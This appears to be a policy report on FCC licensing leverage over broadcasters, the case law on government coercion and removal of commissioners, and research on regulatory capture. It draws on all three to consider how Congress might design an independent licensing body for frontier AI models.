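In September 2025 Kimmel joked that Trump's supporters were exploiting the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Carr said on a podcast on September 17 that ABC could resolve the matter "the easy way or the hard way". He also hinted that local stations could be at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *How FCC's TV License Power Loomed Over Kimmel Affair* (2025). ABC took Kimmel's show off the air indefinitely, then brought it back after six days.

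Carr's threat and the suspension came so close together that a connection is likely. But ABC was also facing anger from conservatives, and Reason concludes that nobody can say how much the threat added. Carr had the same powers when Kimmel returned as when ABC suspended the show. The public reaction had changed, however, and ABC had more to lose by complying. Carr's critics included Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, who compared his behavior to the mafia's.

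On March 14, 2026, Carr accused broadcasters of airing hoaxes about the war with Iran and told them to "correct course before their license renewals come up". He was commenting on a post in which Trump attacked *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FCC Chairman Brendan Carr targets news outlets* (2026). Newspapers don't need licenses, so Carr aimed the warning at television and radio stations, which Trump had not named. He did not identify any false report or say what a corrected one would look like. Stations had to guess what would protect their licenses, and the safest option was to criticize the war less.

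Jamison (2026) notes in *The Government Shouldn't License Speech* that some observers considered such threats empty. Gomez pointed out that no licenses were up for renewal until 2028. But 45 days after Carr's warning, the FCC ordered ABC's stations to apply for renewal early, so owners who had relied on the 2028 date had underestimated the risk.

No station is known to have changed its war coverage because of the warning. Brookings' *The Trump FCC is leveraging public trust for political gain* (2026) predicts that owners will start asking what avoids retaliation instead of what serves the audience, but it offers no measurements. Researchers could compare how war coverage changed after March 14 at stations whose owners had deals pending at the FCC and at stations whose owners did not. If pending deals make owners more likely to yield to threats, coverage should have softened more at the first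 group.

### What the courts forbid

The basic rule comes from the Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent lists of "objectionable" books and magazines to the wholesaler Max Silverstein & Sons, asked for its cooperation and reminded it that the commission could recommend prosecution. A police officer usually visited afterward to see what Silverstein had done. The commission could not prosecute anyone itself, and the state argued that the commission was only giving advice. The Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship because Silverstein had not complied voluntarily.

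The Court also let the publishers sue, although the commission had written only to the wholesaler. A wholesaler that loses a few titles has little reason to go to court, while a publisher may lose its whole investment in a book. In the formula, *C* is small for the wholesaler and large for the publisher. Officials can therefore silence someone more easily by threatening an intermediary, such as a local station that carries a network's show.

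In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Court unanimously applied the rule to Maria Vullo, a New York regulator whom the National Rifle Association accused of pressing companies to cut ties with it. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) explains that officials may try to convince a company but may not coerce it in order to punish someone else's views. Because the Court was reviewing a dismissal, it assumed that the NRA's allegations were true, as The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) stresses, and the NRA still had to prove them. An appeals court dismissed the suit in 2025, before trial, according to the encyclopedia entry *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

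Four weeks after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) made it much harder for third parties to sue. Two states and five social media users accused federal officials, mostly in the Biden administration, of pressing platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court ruled 6–3 that none of them had standing, meaning enough of a personal stake to sue. Each plaintiff had to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform restricted the plaintiff's posts on that topic. To get an injunction, the plaintiff also had to show that this was likely to happen again. The platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and had begun doing so before most of the officials' contacts with them. The plaintiff with the best evidence, the health activist Jill Hines, lost because the pressure had faded by the time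 she sued. Alito (2024), writing for the three dissenters, quoted the trial court's description of a "far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign".

Conservatives brought both of the 2024 cases, mainly against officials of Democratic administrations, and the rulings now apply to a Republican chairman. They should deter the kind of pressure in which an official explicitly threatens a named target and quickly gets a result. Kimmel's case comes closest to that description, but because his show is back on the air, he would have trouble proving that he needed an injunction.

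The rulings do little to deter vague demands and slow approvals. Paramount could easily have shown that it was injured, but it had a strong reason not to sue while it waited for the FCC to approve its merger. A CBS reporter might be willing to sue but would have to prove that a particular official caused a particular story to be dropped. The merger's opponents could not easily challenge the approval either, because the FCC had ruled that none of them qualified as a party. A careful chairman can therefore avoid most of the legal risk by asking for "fairness", naming no program, and letting the company offer concessions.

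### Requests to an AI developer

The formula also applies to a developer waiting for approval of a frontier model. Suppose the new model would earn $100 million a month more than the one it replaces (another invented figure). If refusing a request meant a month's delay, the developer would save money by granting any request that cost less than $100 million. OpenAI has already limited one release at the government's request, though no licensing law required it to.

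Still, there is a good argument for allowing informal requests. An official who learns that a model can help someone make a pathogen should be able to call the developer and ask it to wait. A formal order might take weeks, and a responsible company would want to be called.

Congress could allow such requests with limits like those suggested for early reviews. The official would have to cite a listed danger in writing within a few days, and the request would expire unless the licensing body turned it into an order that the developer could appeal. Congress could also bar the licensing body from accepting voluntary commitments on subjects it has no power to regulate. Otherwise a developer waiting for approval could offer to change how its model answers questions about the president, as Skydance offered to change CBS's news.

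## Capture by the regulated industry: what the studies found

Skydance made promises to the FCC because it needed the agency's approval. Licensing can also favor companies, because an agency that decides who may enter a business can protect the firms already in it. Critics have long accused the FCC of protecting broadcasters this way, and some now expect an AI licensing body to protect the leading labs. The accusation is plausible, but the research behind it is weaker than its popularity suggests.

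### Why an industry might want a regulator

The political scientist Marver Bernstein argued in 1955 that regulatory commissions go through a life cycle. Public anger produces a law and a new agency, which starts out eager but inexperienced. Then the public loses interest, and the agency settles into a routine and avoids fights with the companies it deals with every day. In the last stage it mostly protects them, until a scandal starts the cycle again. The FCC doesn't fit this pattern well, since it adopted some of its strictest rules on broadcasters in the 1960s, when it was about thirty years old.

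Bernstein described industries slowly winning over agencies that others had created to restrain them. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually want regulation from the start, because they need the government's power to keep out competitors. His examples included occupational licenses and state limits on truck weights. He thought the politics favored the industry because its gains are concentrated while the costs are spread among many people. If a rule costs each of five million households $2 a year and gives the $10 million to four companies, each company gains an average of $2.5 million a year, enough to justify hiring lobbyists, while each household has little reason to fight the rule.

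Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague, added politicians to the theory. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where he taught, a politician weighs the industry's campaign money against everyone else's votes and favors whichever side keeps her in office. In the school's example, she might let the companies take $2 from each household but not $50, because people would notice $50.

Later models of capture took unequal information into account, as Dal Bó describes in his 2006 review, *Regulatory Capture*. In these models, legislators cannot see a company's true costs, so they rely on an agency to find out, and the company gains if it can reward the agency for keeping quiet, perhaps with a job. Companies can also choose which facts to supply, or make threats. Dal Bó found much less evidence than theory to report, and called the evidence "scarce". Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence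 and Prevention* (2014), thought this was still broadly true.

### What would prove capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss proposed a standard of proof for claims that an industry has captured a regulation. Someone making this claim should describe what the public interest requires, specifically enough that the description could be proved wrong. They should then show that policy moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

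Much earlier work on capture fails because it stops once it has found someone who gains from a regulation. Stigler told researchers to deduce a law's real purpose from its effects. The economist Roger Noll objected that every regulation moves money around, so researchers will always find someone who gained. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large companies that had met federal limits on cotton dust no longer asked for changes, and concluded that they liked the barrier the limits created for newcomers. Carpenter and Moss answer that inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing any federal policy could also explain why the companies stopped asking.

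In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads. Olney expected the commission to come around to the railroads' view as it aged, so he thought it wiser "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since, but it is evidence of one lawyer's prediction, not of what the commission did.

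The Channel 10 affair in Miami was a corruption scandal, and it would not meet the test for capture. The payments came from a man working for one applicant and mainly hurt the other applicants. Nobody has shown that the money made FCC policy more favorable to broadcasters in general.

The test may be too hard to pass. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, published in the New Rambler Review, Wallach notes that Carpenter and Moss admit that probably no case satisfies it without controversy. Their best candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business before Congress abolished it, but even there they find the airlines' role hard to prove. Companies rarely write down that they are working against the public, so requiring evidence of intent will miss some real capture. A historian trying to show that an agency was captured can reasonably accept that limitation,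 but a legislator designing a new agency needs to know only that the risk is real.

Carpenter and Moss also ask how much harm capture does, which is often the more useful question. They call capture weak if the public is still better off with the rule than without it, and strong if it is not. They suspect that strong capture is rare. Suppose a safety rule is worth $100 million a year to the public and costs $40 million. If industry influence wastes another $30 million, the public still gains $30 million, so repealing the rule would be a mistake. If the waste exceeds $60 million, the public would do better to repeal the rule or start again.

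An industry can also use its influence to get less regulation, by persuading an agency to weaken its rules or not enforce them. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture and think it is now probably more common than the kind Stigler described. Deregulation would be an odd remedy, since it would give the industry what it had lobbied for.

### Who gained from the radio rules

The most developed argument about broadcasting concerns the Radio Act of 1927. Thomas Hazlett argued in 1990 that the courts were already solving the interference problem when Congress passed it. In *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station* (1926), a judge ordered a newcomer to stay at least 50 kilocycles away from an established station's frequency, much as the law might protect a homesteader's claim to land. Hazlett suspects that Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, let the chaos of 1926 continue so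 that Congress would act. The large stations accepted the public interest standard, and in return the law kept new competitors out. A Cato Institute essay adds that the station owners supplied the "public interest" wording.

Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, read the legislative record differently. They agree that some lawmakers knew about the property-rights option, but think Congress rejected it for fear that a few owners would control what the public heard. The number of radio stations was limited in a way the number of newspapers was not, and Moss and Fein think that without this limit Congress might well have left radio to the market. They also ask why politicians who only wanted power over profitable companies didn't regulate every industry this way. They concede that lawmakers may have used the concern about concentrated control as a cover, but see little sign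 of it in the record.

Hazlett (2014) replied in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* that Congress had approved of the Federal Radio Commission's results. After watching the commission work for seven years, Congress re-enacted the 1927 law in full in the Communications Act of 1934. This is a better inference than Viscusi's about cotton dust, because Congress had to vote. Still, members might have kept the old text because they were busy creating a new agency and didn't want to reopen every quarrel.

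One charge of capture against the Radio Commission looks weak. Historians often attribute its 1927 refusal to widen the broadcast band to existing stations that wanted less competition. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence that broadcasters had tried to apply improper pressure, and they found that listeners and equipment manufacturers had wanted the same result, partly to keep costs down. Moss and Carpenter describe the evidence of capture in this episode as "essentially zero". The stations did gain from the decision, but that alone is little evidence that they caused it.

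It is easier to show that broadcasters profited from free licenses and kept them for a long time. According to Hazlett, the House passed a bill to charge license fees in 1932, but it never became law. The FCC imposed fees on its own in the 1970s, and the courts made it refund them. The 1993 auction law exempted broadcasting, as well as the renewal of all existing licenses. Hazlett attributes the long life of free licenses partly to officials' wish to influence what stations broadcast, which the Constitution kept them from doing openly. On this theory, free licenses brought broadcasters profits and also gave politicians influence over them, because a station had a valuable license to lose.

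### Commissioners' careers and votes

Other researchers looked at individual commissioners. William Gormley (1979) found that moves from the broadcasting industry to the FCC were associated with a greater likelihood of decisions favorable to broadcasters, according to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*. Jeffrey Cohen (1986) studied commissioners' departures as well as their arrivals. Departures matter because the hope of a job in the industry could sway a commissioner who had never worked in broadcasting.

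This design can't fully separate the effect of a commissioner's old job from the president's preference, because a president who wants lenient regulation may choose a former broadcaster for that reason. The commission had only seven seats, so few members could have had an industry background at any one time. The comparison also detects influence only when it moves some commissioners more than others, so it would find nothing if broadcasters had influenced all seven equally. Votes that favor broadcasters also aren't proof of capture, since those decisions may still be right for the public.

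Meredith Baker's career shows how hard it is to tell whether industry influenced a single official. Baker, a Republican commissioner, left the FCC for Comcast in 2011, months after the agency approved Comcast's merger with NBC Universal. Carpenter and Moss list the move among cases where capture is plausible, but warn that this is far from proof. A Republican commissioner might well have voted for the merger without the prospect of a job at Comcast.

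*Partisan Balance with Bite* cites a 2007 manuscript in which Daniel Ho found that commissioners' party had "robust and large predictive power over votes", even after allowing for the party of the president who appointed them. NewsLab summarizes a 2020 study by Popiel, who examined 7,530 speeches and statements by FCC commissioners from 1994 to 2017 and found that both party and industry ties shaped the topics they raised. Speeches are weak evidence of how commissioners vote, though, because a commissioner can often talk about consumers and still vote with the industry.

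Cole and Oettinger (1978) could observe things about the FCC that its votes don't show, because Barry Cole had been a consultant to the agency and Mal Oettinger had long covered broadcasting as a reporter. In *Reluctant Regulators*, they wrote that commissioners had in the past ignored the public while developing close ties with the broadcasters they regulated. That fits the FCC's tolerance of WLBT, the Mississippi station that kept black viewers' views off the air. Geller (1974) had already reached a similar diagnosis in *A Modest Proposal To Reform the Federal Communications Commission*, based on the agency's rules and its decisions in individual cases. He called the root problem "overidentification" with the industry's powerful members. Neither account can show how many decisions would have been different if commissioners had spent their time with other people. Both are good evidence that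 the FCC shared broadcasters' outlook, but weaker evidence that broadcasters caused its decisions.

### Captured by an industry or used by a party

Industry capture and partisan leverage are different failures. An industry wants low costs and few rivals whichever party is in power, while a party wants friendly coverage and may hurt the industry to get it. If ABC's owners had captured the FCC, it would not have called in the licenses of their eight stations in 2026. Both failures can occur at once, since an agency may protect broadcasters from competition while its chairman threatens the ones he dislikes.

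Regulators' sympathy for an industry may even protect it from politicians. The challengers who sought the *Washington Post*'s Florida television licenses in 1973 needed an FCC that was willing to take channels away from established owners. Commissioners who identified with those owners had little reason to do that. Nobody has shown that this is why the *Post* kept its licenses, but the company would have been at greater risk of losing them under a commission more hostile to broadcasters.

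A cure for one failure can therefore worsen the other.

| Remedy | Effect on industry capture | Effect on partisan leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Let the president dismiss commissioners freely | A president can remove officials who are too close to the industry | A president can remove officials who refuse to punish critics |
| Make renewal nearly automatic | Poor license holders are harder to replace | Threats to renewal lose much of their force |
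| Bar former industry employees from the commission | Fewer members arrive with industry loyalties, but the agency loses expertise | More seats are open to party loyalists |
| Give commissioners 15-year terms without reappointment, as Geller proposed | Members need no industry support for a second term, but have longer to grow close to the companies | Members outlast the president who chose them, as do any loyalists among them |

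Mine safety provides some evidence that the first remedy has an effect. Moss and Carpenter report that Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees measurably affected enforcement, beyond the industry's influence. This suggests that a new administration can push regulators away from an industry or toward it.

### How AI companies influence the rules

The AI experts who worry about capture mostly fear the corrosive kind. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy specialists for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The specialists' main concerns were that companies would end up with no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues policymakers discussed, thirteen described advocacy such as lobbying, and ten described influence over academic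 research. These figures count opinions about how influence works. They don't show that any particular rule changed, so they don't meet Carpenter and Moss's test.

Documents are better evidence of what a company wanted. In June 2023 Time reported, based on records it obtained from the European Commission, that OpenAI had lobbied in 2022 to soften the European Union's AI Act. The company argued that general-purpose systems like its own should not automatically count as high-risk. A month before the report, Altman had urged Congress to license the most capable models. A company can sincerely want strict rules for dangerous future models and light ones for the products it sells today. That combination also suits OpenAI's business, because the light rules would apply to its current sources of revenue and the strict ones to anyone trying to catch up.

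The main argument that licensing protects incumbents is that it burdens smaller and newer developers more. If approval cost $20 million per model, it would add 1 percent to the cost of a $2 billion model and 40 percent to the cost of a $50 million one. The leading labs would also know the most about testing, so officials would probably copy their methods, and a newcomer with a different approach would have to prove that it was just as safe.

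Supporters of licensing reply that a few large labs also account for most of the risk. A rule limited to frontier models would not cover the $50 million developer. If that developer later built a model as dangerous as the large labs' models, officials would have the same reason to examine it. The leading labs might still gain from the rule, but that alone wouldn't prove capture, just as it didn't for the radio stations of 1927.

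The disagreement depends largely on whether cheaper models are dangerous too. If only the most expensive models can help someone build a biological weapon, a high threshold covers the risk and spares small companies. If cheaper models can also do it, the threshold must be lower, and safety requires burdening small developers. Incumbents benefit from exaggerating the danger of cheap models and small developers benefit from denying it, so officials need test results from someone who works for neither.

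Moss and Carpenter describe Nolan McCarty's argument that in very complex fields even an honest regulator can favor the industry, because the industry has the information. Protecting the regulator from politicians would not solve that problem, and splitting the work among several agencies could spread the few available experts too thin. McCarty recommends careers for technical staff that depend less on the regulated companies. In AI, that would mean paying evaluators well enough that a job at a lab is not the obvious next step, and giving them computers to run their own tests.

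Congress could also make capture easier to detect than it has been at the FCC. It could require the licensing body to publish its safety thresholds before meeting developers about a particular model, and to release the changes each company requested afterward. Researchers could then compare the officials' original thresholds with the companies' requests and the final rule. Gormley had no such record of what broadcasters wanted in each case and had to work from commissioners' careers and decisions.

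## Independent commissioners: fixed terms, party balance and protection from dismissal

Good pay for evaluators and published thresholds might protect a licensing body from the companies it regulates. To protect regulators from the president, Congress traditionally created independent commissions, which have several members from both parties serving fixed terms that the president cannot easily cut short. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents may dismiss the members of most such commissions at will, and the commissions' other protections depend heavily on protection from dismissal.

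### How the parts fit together

Staggered terms make a new president wait. If terms are evenly spaced and everyone serves to the end, the wait is easy to calculate.

| Body | Seats | Term | Seats that open in four years | Years until a majority has opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC | 5 | 5 years | 4 | 3 |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 5 | 7 years | About 3 | About 4 |
| Federal Reserve Board | 7 | 14 years | 2 | 8 |

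Presidents usually need less time, because some members already share their party and others leave early. At the FTC, which polices unfair business practices, the Democratic chair Lina Khan followed custom and resigned soon after President Trump took office in 2025.

The cap on members from one party keeps a president from filling every vacancy with allies, and the quorum keeps one or two members from acting alone. For-cause removal protection, which allows dismissal only for stated misconduct or neglect, keeps the president from creating vacancies.

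The law never explicitly protected FCC commissioners from dismissal, whereas the FTC's law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The FCC's independence therefore rested partly on custom. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that the Securities and Exchange Commission had no written protection either, and that this had generally made no difference in practice. A dismissed FCC commissioner could also once have argued that the law implied protection, because in 1958 the Court had read one into a law that did not mention it. But in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that without some protection from removal, a term only limits how long an officer may serve. On that reading, an FCC commissioner's five-year term does not prevent earlier dismissal.

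### Whether the design changes decisions

Daniel Ho's finding that party strongly predicted FCC commissioners' votes suggests that a party cap puts people who vote differently on a commission. *Partisan Balance with Bite*, a law review article that cites Ho, found that the caps have mattered more in recent decades. Presidents used to fill the other party's seats with the members most sympathetic to them, but such people became harder to find as the parties sorted themselves by ideology.

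Having an opposition member is not the same as changing the result, as Gomez's losing vote against the Skydance merger showed. A simple model gives a sense of what opposition members are worth. Suppose the White House wants an agency to punish a critic. The two opposition members always refuse, and each of the president's allies refuses with the same probability, independently of the others. (The probabilities are invented.)

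| Who decides | Chance the request fails if each ally refuses 10% of the time | Chance if each ally refuses 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Three allies and two opposition members | 27% | 6% |
| One agency head | 10% | 2% |
| Three allies, after the president dismisses the opposition | 3% | 0.1% |

One ally's refusal is enough to defeat the request while the opposition is present, but two allies must refuse once the opposition has gone. A commission that has lost its minority is therefore easier to pressure than a single official who is equally willing to refuse. Fear of dismissal makes this worse by moving everyone from the middle column to the right-hand one.

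Real commissioners influence one another, so the model exaggerates the differences. It also leaves out an advantage of having one person in charge, that the public knows whom to blame. Roberts relied on that point in *Slaughter*, quoting Alexander Hamilton's warning that a plural executive "tends to conceal faults".

The model also assumes that the request comes to a vote. At the FCC, the chair runs the staff and largely decides what the others vote on. Suppose five members want a rule with a strictness of 1, 3, 6, 8 and 9 on a ten-point scale, and the present rule is at 2. If members could propose any level, the rule would end up at 6, the middle member's preference. But a chair who wants 9 can limit the vote to a choice between 9 and the present 2. The member at 6 is closer to 9, so the chair's proposal wins three to two. If the present rule were at 8 and a majority wanted 6, the chair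 could keep it at 8 by never scheduling a vote.

Some of the FCC's most disputed recent actions needed no vote. Its Media Bureau ordered ABC to apply early for license renewals, and Carr threatened the network over Jimmy Kimmel in a podcast interview. Ho's study counted votes, so it could not detect such actions. The only protection party balance offers against them is a commissioner from the other party who can object in public.

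Comparing commissions with single-head agencies is hard because Congress chose each structure to suit the subject. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who favors protection from dismissal, wrote in *Slaughter* that nobody could seriously doubt that the FTC's priorities had shifted from one administration to the next. So protected commissions also followed elections, though perhaps more slowly. Researchers could test this better by comparing the same commissioners' votes before and after *Slaughter*. They would have to start well before 2025, because the dismissals that year, which led to the case, had already given commissioners a reason to be careful.

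### The rule of 1935

President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, an outspoken conservative and Republican member of the FTC, in 1933 without alleging any of the faults that the law listed as grounds for dismissal. Humphrey died soon afterward, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. Nine years earlier, in *Myers v. United States*, it had held that a president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. The justices distinguished the FTC by describing its work as "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative", meaning that it helped courts and Congress and exercised none of the president's power.

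Congress went on to create dozens of agencies on this model. However, the law protected Humphrey himself poorly. His estate won some money, but Roosevelt kept the commissioner he wanted.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse either of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, which considered itself bound by *Humphrey's Executor*. The Supreme Court suspended the district court's order, so she stayed out of office. It then took the case before the appeals court had ruled, and on June 29, 2026, decided for Trump by six votes to three.

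Roberts began with the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president. No president can carry out the laws without subordinates, and Roberts reasoned that they answer to the president only if the president can dismiss them. He found support in *Myers* and in the First Congress, which in 1789 rejected the idea that the Senate must approve dismissals.

He then argued that the reasoning behind *Humphrey's Executor* no longer held. In later cases the Court had held that suing to enforce a law and writing rules under it are both executive tasks, and in 1988 it had acknowledged that even the FTC of 1935 had some executive power. If all of an agency's work is executive, there is no reason to treat its members differently. Roberts did not think the case was close, because today's FTC writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies for penalties that have run into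 billions of dollars.

Slaughter pointed to precedent and to Congress's long reliance on it. She also argued that Congress may impose reasonable limits on dismissal. Roberts replied that this would let Congress take control of the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department away from the president. He found the precedent badly reasoned, inconsistent with later cases and hard to apply, and the Court overruled what was left of it.

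Sotomayor wrote the dissent, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. Both sides accept that the First Congress let the president dismiss department heads without asking the Senate. Roberts concluded from that vote that dismissal belongs to the executive power, so Congress can't restrict it. Sotomayor answered that members in 1789 were deciding who could dismiss an officer and never voted on whether a law could limit the reasons. She seems right about the debate, because no version of the bill contained such a limit, but that leaves open whether Congress can impose one. Her better evidence is that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had accepted these limits since 1887.

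She also explained how dismissals can weaken the other protections. A president can get around a party cap by firing everyone from the other party, and can cut long terms short. Enough dismissals could reduce a commission to its chair. When she wrote, the FTC had two members, both Republicans.

### Independence from the president, dependence on Congress

Roberts argued that insulating an agency from the president does not insulate it from politics and often makes it more obedient to Congress, which controls its powers and usually its money. He took part of this argument from a 2009 opinion in an FCC case and part from a 2001 article by Kagan, who dissented.

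The broadcast record partly supports him, since pressure from members of Congress helped produce both the family viewing policy and the first reversal in the WWL case. But Roosevelt was also involved in the WWL case, and Kennedy, Nixon and Trump each made demands of their own. The ruling does not reduce Congress's influence over budgets, so commissioners now face both that pressure and the threat of dismissal.

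Gorsuch voted with the majority but worried about the result. Congress gave these agencies power to write rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it expected them to be independent, and the president now controls all of that power. His examples included Carr's remark about the easy way and the hard way. He pointed out that a company that survived one agency's investigation could face new rules from a second and a prosecution involving a third. He also noted that Congress can hand over a power by a simple majority but may need two-thirds of each house to take it back, because the president can veto the repeal.

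### Why the Federal Reserve was different

On the same day, the Court refused to let Trump remove Lisa Cook from the board of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. He had tried to fire her in August 2025 over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. No president had fired a governor in the bank's 111 years. By law, governors serve fourteen-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause".

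The government argued that courts could not review the president's reason, that almost any concern about a governor's conduct was a sufficient reason, and that a court could not keep Cook in office during the lawsuit. Roberts, writing for five justices, thought that accepting any of these arguments would turn the protection into employment at will. The Court decided the application on procedure. Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding, and a social media post demanding her resignation did not provide them. Trump may try again to remove her if he follows the proper steps, and a court could then examine the charge.

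Unlike Humphrey and Slaughter, Cook kept her seat while she contested her dismissal. Her protection has therefore held so far, although the courts have not yet ruled on the allegation against her.

DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), a law firm's note for clients, explains the Fed's exception by classing it among bodies that exercise no executive power. In the *Cook* opinion, Roberts relied on history, tracing the Fed's independence to the First and Second Banks of the United States, chartered in 1791 and 1816, whose directors answered mainly to private shareholders. Hamilton had feared that even a suspicion of political control would ruin the first bank's credit. The Fed sets its own budget, and representatives of privately owned regional banks help decide its policy.

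The exception for the Fed is the weakest point in the majority's position. The Fed can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day, a power much like those that made the FTC executive, and Sotomayor asked why only central banking should benefit from the founders' caution about political interference. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority in both cases. The exception is still safer than the five-to-four vote suggests, because only Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the governors' protection is unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) treats the protection's validity as part of the holding, although the case reached the Court on a request for temporary relief.

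### What Congress could still build for AI

An agency that writes safety rules for frontier models, judges applications and penalizes violations would be doing the same kind of work as the FTC, so the president could dismiss its members even if the law protected them from dismissal. Congress could not easily rely on the Fed's exception. Roberts wrote in a footnote that he was not suggesting Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy, and AI licensing would be a clear example of such a power.

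| Design | Could the president dismiss the people who decide? | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing commission with fixed terms | Yes | Settled by *Slaughter* |
| The same, with a cap on each party | Yes, so one party can be left alone | Dismissals settled, the cap itself not decided |
| Body that only tests models and reports | Perhaps not | Untested |
| Special court for licensing disputes | Perhaps not | Left open by *Slaughter* |
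| Ordinary federal courts | No | Settled |
| Private certifier | No | Untested if the law makes its approval compulsory |
| State agency | No | Valid unless it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution |

The testing body is the most promising of the untested designs. Roberts wrote that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and mentioned powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that may merely assist Congress. Thomas did not join that part of the opinion, so it had five votes. A body that examined models and published its findings might fit Roberts's description, and Congress could try protecting its members from dismissal. But the powers that would make the body more useful would also weaken its legal position. Fining companies that refuse access to unreleased models looks like enforcement, and so does automatically blocking the release of a model that fails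 a test.

A special court would resemble the Tax Court, and *Slaughter* did not decide whether that court's judges can keep their protection from dismissal. DLA Piper reports that in December 2025 a federal appeals court let the president dismiss members of the boards that hear labor disputes and federal employees' appeals, even though those boards mostly decide cases. The day after *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court declined to hear a former board member's case, which left the appeals court's ruling in place without endorsing it.

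Congress could also use a quorum rule to discourage a president from dismissing the minority members. If no more than three of five members may come from one party and the quorum is four, a commission without any opposition members cannot vote. The FCC's quorum of three does not prevent this. Congress would also have to forbid the staff to act in the commission's place. But an agency without a quorum could not approve any model, which might suit a president who wanted to stop releases. The two opposition members could also block approvals by staying away. If the law instead allowed releases whenever the commission lacked a quorum, dangerous models could be released. Courts have not decided whether such a quorum is an ordinary rule of procedure or an unlawful penalty for using the power to dismiss.

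If a court struck down the commissioners' protection from dismissal, the president would probably gain control of the whole licensing power that Congress had meant for independent members. Roberts noted that the Court has usually removed an invalid protection and left the rest of the agency's law intact. Congress could write a different outcome into the law, for example by requiring the agency to get a judge's order to block a release if its members lost their protection. It could also make the licensing power expire after a few years unless both houses renewed it, which would answer Gorsuch's worry about the veto.

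The president cannot dismiss private certifiers or state officials, but both are open to other pressures. Developers may choose or pay a private certifier, which brings back the problem of capture. A law that let a private group forbid a release would also face a legal challenge for delegating public power to a private body. State officials answer to governors or voters, who have party loyalties too, and Congress can override state rules.

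The technical staff may matter as much as the commissioners, because they would run the tests. *Slaughter* did not decide whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officials and career employees, though Sotomayor warned that its reasoning could apply to them too. Gorsuch cited a 2026 rule that makes it easier to dismiss people in tens of thousands more federal positions. An evaluator who could be dismissed over an unwelcome test result would be in the same position as a commissioner without tenure, but would get much less public attention.

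## Hearings, burdens of proof and rules on private contacts

Officials whom a president can fire still have to follow procedures. The FCC must offer a hearing before it takes a license away, and in many contested cases commissioners may not talk privately with one side. These rules have worked best for owners who only wanted to keep their licenses. They have done little for companies that needed the FCC's approval by a certain date, because a hearing takes longer than most deals can be held open.

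### Revocation and renewal, step by step

Revocation begins with an order to show cause, which must state the matters under inquiry and give the owner at least thirty days' notice before it has to appear. Before issuing the order, the agency must describe the problem in writing and give the owner a chance to fix it, unless the conduct was willful or the public interest requires speed.

If the owner contests the charges, the case normally goes to an administrative law judge, an agency official who hears the evidence and works apart from the staff bringing the case. The staff present their evidence first and carry the burden of proof. The judge writes an initial decision, which the losing side can appeal to the commissioners. If the commissioners revoke the license, they must publish their findings and reasons, and the owner can appeal to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

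A renewal case begins when the station's owner applies. If the FCC cannot find that the station meets the three-part renewal test, it issues a hearing designation order, which lists the issues for the hearing. The same kind of judge may preside, but the owner normally has to prove its case. The law lets the FCC decide who carries the burden of proof on issues raised in a petition to deny.

| | Revocation in mid-term | Renewal |
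|---|---|---|
| Who begins | The FCC, with an order to show cause | The owner, by applying |
| What somebody must prove | That the owner gave one of the listed grounds for revocation | That the station served the public interest without serious violations or a pattern of abuse |
| Who must prove it | The FCC | Normally the owner |
| Result if the evidence is evenly balanced | The owner keeps the license | The FCC can refuse to renew |

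Suppose a station has lost a year of hiring records and the witnesses disagree about what happened. The gap in the evidence hurts the FCC in a revocation case but the station in a renewal case.

### Did the FCC choose early renewal to avoid revocation?

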